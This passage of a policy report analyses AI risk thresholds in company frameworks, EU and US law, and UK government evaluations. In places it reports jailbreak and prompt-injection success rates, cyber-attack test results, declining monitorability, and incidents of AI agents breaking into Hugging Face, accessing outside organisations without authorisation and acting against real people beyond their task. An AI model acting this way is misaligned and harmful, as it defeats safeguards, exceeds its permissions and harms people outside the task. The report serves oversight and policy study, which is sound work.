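Learning from failure has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, split it up or invent a better excuse. Later attempts are therefore more likely to succeed than the first. In one of Meta's tests of resistance to misuse, attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 2.8% of the time with a single message and 11.2% in conversations of up to ten turns.

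The method of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter for restricted biology questions missed 3% of ordinary requests but 20% of those that included a prompt injection, which is text written to override a system's instructions. The model might still refuse a request that the filter misses. Grok 4.20 complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, but with 30% on a test of malicious tasks for AI agents. The 64% is therefore too high for someone who keeps repeating the same request, and may be too low for a skilled attacker.

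Even a correct figure for repeated attempts would measure only the chance of getting an answer, not the risk, because the answer may be wrong, useless or available in a library. At a 5% success rate per attempt, someone who needs answers to five different questions and makes 20 independent attempts at each has only about an 11% chance of getting all five. In the N × b × h formula used for Astra, xAI's limit restricted only b, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The limit stayed at 5% whether ten people or 10,000 were trying to build a weapon, and whether the model's knowledge matched a student's or a specialist's. A risk threshold would have to require a lower b as N or h grew.

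### Meta adds numbers and xAI removes them

Meta's 2026 framework includes its own test limits, which it presents as illustrative and open to revision. The two limits for loss of control apply only to models with certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours.

| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to BioTIER, a set of biosecurity prompts | At least 80% | 97.7% |
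| The same prompts with typical adversarial attacks | At least 40% | 96.8% |
| Honesty on MASK | At least 40% | 95.7% |
| Misaligned behaviour as an agent | At most 50% | 1.1% |

Muse Spark 1.1 could do far worse and still meet every limit. Its predecessor scored 47.7% on the last test, just inside the limit. The MASK limit allows lies in up to 60% of cases, which is looser than xAI's limit was. A system that gave unsafe answers to 60% of biosecurity prompts under attack would meet the second limit, even though an attacker would rarely need more than a few tries to get an unsafe answer. These limits can identify a very bad model, but meeting them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

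xAI (2026) removed both of its limits from the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June. It now undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, compare the result with risk tiers, and leave a safety margin. On paper this comes closer to a true risk threshold than anything in the 2025 policy. But the framework contains no estimates, tiers or margins, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of all the evidence. xAI also concedes that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

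SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August under the company's new name, still has sections on refusing weapons requests and on a revised version of MASK. Readers can follow the scores from one model to the next, but the framework no longer gives a score at which the company would have to hold a model back.

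## European and American law: how much risk triggers a duty

In June 2026, xAI promised probability estimates, risk tiers and a safety margin, which match what the European Union expects from developers of the most advanced models. EU law has made parts of the companies' safety frameworks legal duties since August 2025, and Californian law has done so since January 2026. Both laws define the risks they cover partly by likelihood, but neither specifies how likely a risk must be before a developer has to stop.

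### Six steps in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Its definition of risk includes probability, as safety engineers' definition does. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The experts who chaired the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

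Before placing a model on the market, a provider that follows the Code goes through these steps:

| Step | What the provider must do | Is a probability required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Consider four named risks and look for others | No |
| Build scenarios | Describe how each risk might come about | No |
| Estimate risks | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Yes, in numbers or words |
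| Set acceptance criteria | Define risk tiers by model capability | No, but tiers may include risk estimates |
| Add a safety margin | Allow for errors, later improvements and failing safeguards | Not explicitly |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The provider must take its estimate into account |

Plausibility is enough for the first two steps, identifying risks and writing scenarios. Every provider must consider CBRN attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, however unlikely it thinks they are. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no category for manipulation, and Google's manipulation level is still exploratory. To find other risks, the provider uses a list of characteristics, such as how fast the harm could happen and whether it would be reversible. Likelihood is not on the list, although the Code refers readers to the legal definition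 of risk in cases of doubt. A scenario only has to describe a way a risk "might materialise", and the provider decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail.

That judgement affects the test results. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. A scenario about a professional hacking group therefore requires much more effort than one about a lone novice, and the extra effort may reveal abilities that a simpler test would miss.

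The Code first requires providers to estimate probability at the third step, but it lets them express the estimate in words. It gives three examples of an acceptable estimate: a single score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a pair of numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. A single score does not show the probability. A 10% chance of €1 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of €100 billion both have an expected loss of €100 million, so a provider might call both "moderate", although they may well need different precautions.

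AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the requirement as progress, because companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. That seems right, since even an estimate in words makes a provider consider how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which a capability test leaves out.

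### Where the estimate meets the threshold

At the fourth step, the Code requires the provider to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider may add risk estimates to the definition. It may use a different kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four named ones. For a biological attack, a provider would therefore have to define capability tiers even if it also set a limit such as "less than one chance in 10,000 per year".

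The Code therefore requires providers to give a probability when they analyse a risk and a capability level when they set the limit. Providers must also explain how their tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. This is close to the proposal by Koessler and colleagues to derive capability limits from risk limits, but they wanted companies or regulators to start by stating how much risk is acceptable, which the Code does not require anyone to do.

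The two measures can give different results. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", while METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the relevant capability threshold. The Code requires a provider in that position to take both findings into account but has no rule for which one prevails.

Providers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may give the forecast as a probability distribution. A regulator could learn more from this forecast than from Google's alert thresholds, because it would show how soon a provider expects to need stronger safeguards.

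The safety margin has to cover improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. Providers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. In the earlier example, where the threshold is a score of 80, a provider should act at 71 or earlier if its past assessments were 5 points too low on average and it expects 4 points of improvement before the next one. Allowing for the same random test error as before lowers the cut-off to 66 if the provider tolerates a 16% chance that a model has really reached the tier, or to 61 if it tolerates 2%. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

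Under the Code's last and strictest step, a provider may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model, then repeat the risk assessment before proceeding. Both stopping and resuming depend on the provider's own definition of "acceptable".

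The provider must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is valuable because it commits the provider in advance to what would change its decision. The public sees only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

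Providers must also specify who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, so it offers a detailed checklist. A framework that leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", as Google's does, seems to need more detail.

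### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the first choice and these powers as a way to act when talks are not enough.

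For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. If a pause would cost that company €5 billion, the fine alone would still be cheaper than pausing. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger incentive because it threatens the revenue the company would be trying to protect. A Commission spokesman publicly raised that possibility on 11 September, but only for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

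The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about how they assess and reduce that risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

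Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary. If the Act does not cover such models, a provider could have no binding duty before release, when a decision to pause matters most. OpenAI paused Astra at that stage, in August 2026.

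The AI Office also has few people to check what providers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit.

More staff at the EU AI Office would not settle what counts as acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office enforces the law using definitions it has little power over and that still depend partly on providers' own criteria. She proposes publicly classifying providers' choices, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without requiring any particular choice. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem in biology, where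 providers use different methods and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. It adds that trusted access programmes receive less consistent attention than ordinary releases. These programmes need their own assessment because they can remove safeguards, as when Google's Fairwind Program gave vetted experts Argon without its usual cyber guardrails.

Martino Lena's proposal would at least show when one provider accepts a 2% chance of having missed a dangerous capability and another accepts 16%, though someone would still have to decide whether 16% is too high.

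### California: foreseeable, material and large

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework.

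The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood.

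The "single incident" condition excludes some large harms. If criminals used a model for 100 unrelated attacks that each destroyed $50 million of property, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would reach the limit. The limit is also far above the damage from most known AI-assisted crime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The ransom demands went up to $500,000, so 17 payments of that size would have totalled $8.5 million.

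SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In American negligence law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it was unlikely. Under that standard, a credible threat scenario would be enough to show that a harm was foreseeable. A developer that had described an AI-assisted biological attack in its own framework could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

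Which risks count under SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" then depends on what "material" means. Lawyers more often use the word to mean important enough to affect a decision than to mean physical, although Lawfare paraphrases the phrase as a "foreseeable and physical danger". In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied the same idea to SB 53, a 0.01% chance of 100,000 deaths (10 expected deaths) could be more material than a 1% chance of 60 deaths (0.6 expected deaths).

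Evidence of materiality would have to go beyond a scenario. It could include uplift tests, the number of people likely to attempt an attack, and the rate at which safeguards fail. The law does not require a developer to combine these into a probability, and a court could judge materiality without one.

This vagueness does less harm than it would in a law that stopped releases, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to plan, assess and disclose. These duties are a small burden compared with the harm from a catastrophe, so they are worth imposing even when the probability is low. Inside Global Tech (2025) lists among them the management of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so California's law may cover more of the development process than the EU's. But SB 53 does not specify a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

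A developer can also change its own limits. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The publication requirement makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly but does not prevent a developer from dropping one.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban may have the unwelcome effect of discouraging numerical estimates. Cautious lawyers will probably prefer that a developer call a risk "low" rather than publish an estimate of 0.1%, because the word is much harder to prove wrong.

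### The Carnegie study

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, takes a more favourable view of the law. It argues that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims.

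Singer and colleagues describe the checking as unfinished. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. They think the governance of advanced AI should not end with SB 53, and they call for a stronger system of evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that automates AI research.

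Their argument helps explain why a law might not say how much risk requires a developer to stop, since a legislature that does not know the risks can reasonably ask for information first. But lawmakers would learn little about where to set a limit from frameworks that rate risks "low" or "moderate" on different scales. California would learn more from the same duty if it specified a common format for estimates, even one with wide ranges.

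### New York drops its limit on risk

According to the Carnegie study, New York and Illinois have followed SB 53. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

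That was a risk threshold expressed in words. American judges often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its burden with the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. This is the same rule as p × L > C, which determines when an action is worth its cost. A court could therefore have found a small probability of harm unreasonable if the possible harm was large and the burden of the safeguards was small.

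Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and no longer contains the prohibition. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The act does not set a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model.

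### Who has to prove what

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). But the company also circulated a confidential draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

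This reverses the burden of proof in a rule-out test. Under Anthropic's own 2025 policy, doubt about whether a model had a dangerous capability led to more protection. The draft bill would instead leave such a model on the market, because the government would not have proved its case.

Suppose a rule-out test requires the developer to show that, on the available evidence, the probability that a model is too dangerous to release is below 5%. Suppose also that a court requires the government to show that this probability is above 50%, the usual standard in American civil cases. If the probability is between 5% and 50%, the rule-out test blocks the release and the court allows it. Astra may well have been in that range on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

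The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If blocking a safe model costs B and releasing a dangerous one costs D, a block has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B/(B + D).

The probability of danger that justifies blocking a model is 50% only if releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one do equal damage. If releasing a dangerous model does 19 times as much damage, the cut-off is 5%. A law about catastrophes should therefore usually require less than proof that danger is more likely than not.

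The word "imminent" raises the government's burden further. A model may be able to help with a biological attack, but if nobody knows of a group planning one, it would be hard to show that a catastrophe is about to happen. The company would also hold most of the evidence, particularly before release.

There are good reasons not to put the whole burden of proof on developers. No set of tests can prove that a capability is absent, and officials who only had to express doubt could block any model, perhaps for political reasons. A court would guard against that. Under one compromise, the government would first have to show a plausible scenario and evidence that the model has the abilities the scenario requires. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards make the remaining probability of harm acceptably low.

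The Next Web reported that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but its reply did not address the burden of proof.

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors will need such standards, because without an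 agreed limit on risk they can check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

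## Government evaluations and the UK National Risk Register

In the UK, separate government institutions test AI models and assess the dangers facing the country. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what models can do but does not turn its results into a probability of harm. The National Risk Register describes possible disasters and estimates how likely each one is, but it has no such estimate for AI.

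### What the institutes measure

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the American centre's new name, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" is a stricter standard than "plausible". Evaluators can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but demonstrating in advance that a model could escape human control is much harder.

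Most published results are success rates on tasks. A success rate applies only to the tasks in the test. In guidance summarised by ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes it from the rate to expect on similar tasks outside the test. Like developers, the institutes also test how well safeguards withstand misuse.

Uplift is harder to measure because it requires people. In a controlled study, researchers assign participants at random to attempt a task with or without the model. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet and 15 of 50 complete it with a model's help. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. The methods are still unsettled. NIST published draft guidance on 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February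 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

### Testing Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI had early access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes AISI's task as finding out whether the model really was a large advance in hacking ability.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

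In July, AISI and CAISI used the same simulation to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Results published (2026) | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
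| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI gave organisations advice, such as installing security updates and controlling access, but did not estimate how likely an attack was.

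AISI's negative findings soon went out of date. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that models are becoming harder to monitor. This also makes negative results less reassuring, because it is harder to tell whether a model has hidden an ability.

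The two governments also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which OpenAI later tested Astra. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

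AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. Once weights are public, anyone can run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

A weaker model can pose more risk than a stronger one if its safeguards are less effective, so ranking models by ability does not reliably rank them by risk. Suppose a leading model completes an attack in seven of ten attempts, but its safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers (an invented figure). An attacker who picks that model has a 7% chance of success (0.7 × 0.1). With a model that succeeds once in ten attempts and has no effective safeguards, the chance is 10%.

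CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was also mainly a ranking. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models overall. For cyber abilities alone, AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind leading closed models. These lags help with planning because they suggest how long defenders have before an ability now behind a company's safeguards becomes available without them, but they do not indicate how many people would use it to cause harm.

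An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came closer to making a claim about harm. It concluded that the models' security shortcomings "may pose risks" to users and to US national security. This is a plausibility judgement that would be true at almost any probability of harm.

### Who decides what follows

Neither government's evaluation of Mythos Preview or Kimi K3 set a score at which anyone had to act. The developers still decided whether to release their models or keep them available. OpenAI likewise decided what AISI's test results meant for Astra's release. NIST mentions no power to block a model in its description of its centre, but the European Commission has such powers.

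Under this division of work, an evaluator's findings cannot block a release. This makes them easier to write honestly, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports, and gives developers less reason to refuse the evaluator access. But it also means a government can publish evidence of a dangerous ability without any official having to decide whether the danger is acceptable.

In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing.

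AISI did not need a probability to decide on the pause, because the harm had already happened. Its conditions for resuming were a list of measures, which made them easy to check. But such a list does not show how likely another incident is, so AISI could complete every item and still be running too great a risk.

### How the National Risk Register works

The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 95 risks, from floods and pandemics to terrorism and cyberattacks.

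For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Panels of experts challenge the assessments. The scenario then gets separate scores from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and depends on the most severe of them.

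The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious risks such as terrorism, because these can change faster. The same score therefore means a higher yearly chance for an attack than for an accident. The last two columns of this table convert the register's bands into yearly figures, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Likelihood over the whole period | Per year, accidents and natural hazards | Per year, malicious risks |
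|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

One of the most serious entries is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X". In the scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and health and care services face much higher demand for several years. The government puts the likelihood at 5–25% and rates the impact 5, or "catastrophic". It advises businesses to plan for long staff absences and broken supply chains, and charities to prepare to help with vaccination. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local emergency planners use scenarios like this one to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out.

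The register therefore uses plausibility to decide what goes into a scenario, then probability to help rank that scenario against other dangers. Readers also need the percentages, because the words alone can make the same likelihood look like opposite assessments. The government's guide calls a 5–25% likelihood "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls it "highly unlikely".

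Neither score determines when the government must act. The preparations don't depend much on what causes a disaster. A hospital without power needs a generator whether the cause was a storm, a faulty cable or a hacker. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition of the register, describes the risks as a basis for planning for consequences that different risks share.

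This makes economic sense. Suppose a generator costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £200 million. Under the C/L rule, it is worth buying if the chance of a power failure is above 5%. If there are five independent causes, each with a 2% chance, no single cause justifies buying the generator, but the chance of at least one occurring is about 9.6%, which is above the threshold. So a government can prepare for some consequences of an AI-assisted attack without knowing how likely AI is to cause one. Safeguards on a model are different because they prevent only harms that involve that model.

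### What the likelihood refers to

The Cabinet Office's method assigns the likelihood to the reasonable worst-case scenario, not to the risk as a whole, so the 5–25% in the disease X entry is not the chance of any new pandemic. A milder pandemic could be more likely, and a worse one is possible. When the UK Health Security Agency published its own assessment of health risks in June 2026, it said the scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

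In this example with invented figures, a flood can happen at three levels of severity over five years:

| Flood | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% | £1 billion | £200 million |
| Reasonable worst case | 2% | £20 billion | £400 million |
| Extreme | 0.1% | £600 billion | £600 million |

The register would show only the middle row and give its likelihood as 1–5%. That row accounts for a third of the total expected loss of £1.2 billion. Half of the total comes from the extreme flood, which the method excludes because it is too unlikely.

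Excluding extreme outcomes is acceptable for emergency planning, because a service that can handle the middle case can also handle a milder one, and there may be no affordable plan that is enough for the extreme one. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity, because that decision should account for every outcome the activity makes more likely. AI frameworks are largely about extreme outcomes, so this method would leave out much of what they are for.

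The top of the impact scale causes a similar problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the register counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. A pandemic that made 35 million people ill and killed 1% of them would cause 350,000 deaths but get the same score as an event that caused 1,001. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, which is already in the register's top category.

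An older method paper for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, lists reasons to leave a risk out, including a chance below 1 in 100,000 that the scenario will occur within one to two years and a lack of enough evidence to assess the risk. Under a rule-out test, by contrast, missing evidence is a reason to act as though the danger is real. Both rules make sense for their purposes. Planners with limited money can't prepare for everything they know nothing about, whereas a developer is creating the danger and can hold it back until it knows more. But a register built on the older rule could omit an unfamiliar AI risk because evidence is missing, even though the same gap would lead a cautious developer to add safeguards.

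### How the register treats AI

The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register classes AI as a chronic risk. The register's likelihood and impact scores are for acute risks, which are discrete events such as a fire or an attack. Chronic risks develop over many years, and the government assesses them in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the skill an attacker needs.

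In February 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department keeps its own register of AI risks, which does include loss of control.

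The classification suits gradual effects, such as a growing dependence on AI systems, better than sudden events that would need an emergency response, such as an engineered pandemic or an escaped model. Some of these sudden events would fall under existing entries for pandemics or attacks with biological weapons. Those entries are enough for planning hospital beds, but they do not show how much of the likelihood is due to AI, or whether a new model has changed it.

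### From a test score to a likelihood band

The 2026 register has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. In the scenario, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software, causing disruption that takes months to repair. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. AISI's results seem relevant to this entry, but they provide only one of the quantities needed to estimate its likelihood.

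The government would need to estimate how many groups want to carry out such an attack, how many of them can use a capable model despite its safeguards, how often they can get into the company's network, and how often the model can then complete the attack against real defences. "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside the network and has no defenders, so it gives a rough upper limit for the last quantity and no information about the other three.

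Suppose that over two years four groups want to attack. Each has a 50% chance of getting a model to help, and each group that succeeds in this has a 20% chance of getting into the network. The table shows how the likelihood of at least one successful attack depends on the model's success rate once inside.

| Success rate once inside the network | Likelihood over two years | Register score |
|---|---|---|
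| 60%, as in the May test | 22% | 4 |
| 30%, as in the April test | 11% | 4 |
| 3%, if defences stop nine in ten of those attacks | 1.2% | 3 |
| 0.3%, if they stop 99 in 100 | 0.12% | 1 |

The large improvement between April and May does not change the score in this example, but the effect of real defences, which has not been measured, lowers it from 4 to 1. A test with realistic defenders would therefore be more useful for the register than another test without them, and AISI plans to build simulations that include such defenders.

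Better tests would still not show how many groups want to attack, and that number may rise when a model makes attacks easier. The register also covers attacks made without AI, so the government would have to estimate those separately to find out how much risk a new model adds. Risk modellers are trying to connect these quantities, mostly using expert estimates.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

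The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, reviews the research on general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks among the report's growing concerns. Like the Carnegie study of SB 53, the report warns governments against both acting too early and waiting too long, a problem it calls an "evidence dilemma".

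The dilemma is less severe for cheap measures than for expensive ones. In the earlier example, the harm would cost $100 billion, safeguards cost $50 million and a pause costs $5 billion. If the chance of the harm is 0.2% a year and a one-year study would settle whether the danger is real, waiting for the study has an expected cost of $200 million. That is four times the price of the safeguards, so it makes sense to introduce them now. Waiting could be worthwhile before a pause, because the study might show that the $5 billion expense is unnecessary.

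This reasoning works only if the study still applies when it is finished. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower held for about a month, so a government that waits a year for evidence about one model may get it after developers have replaced the model.

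## Risk models that put probabilities on scenarios

Between December 2025 and January 2026, three groups of researchers proposed ways to estimate quantities that tests of AI models don't measure, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do. All three groups first describe how harm could happen and then assign probabilities to it.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

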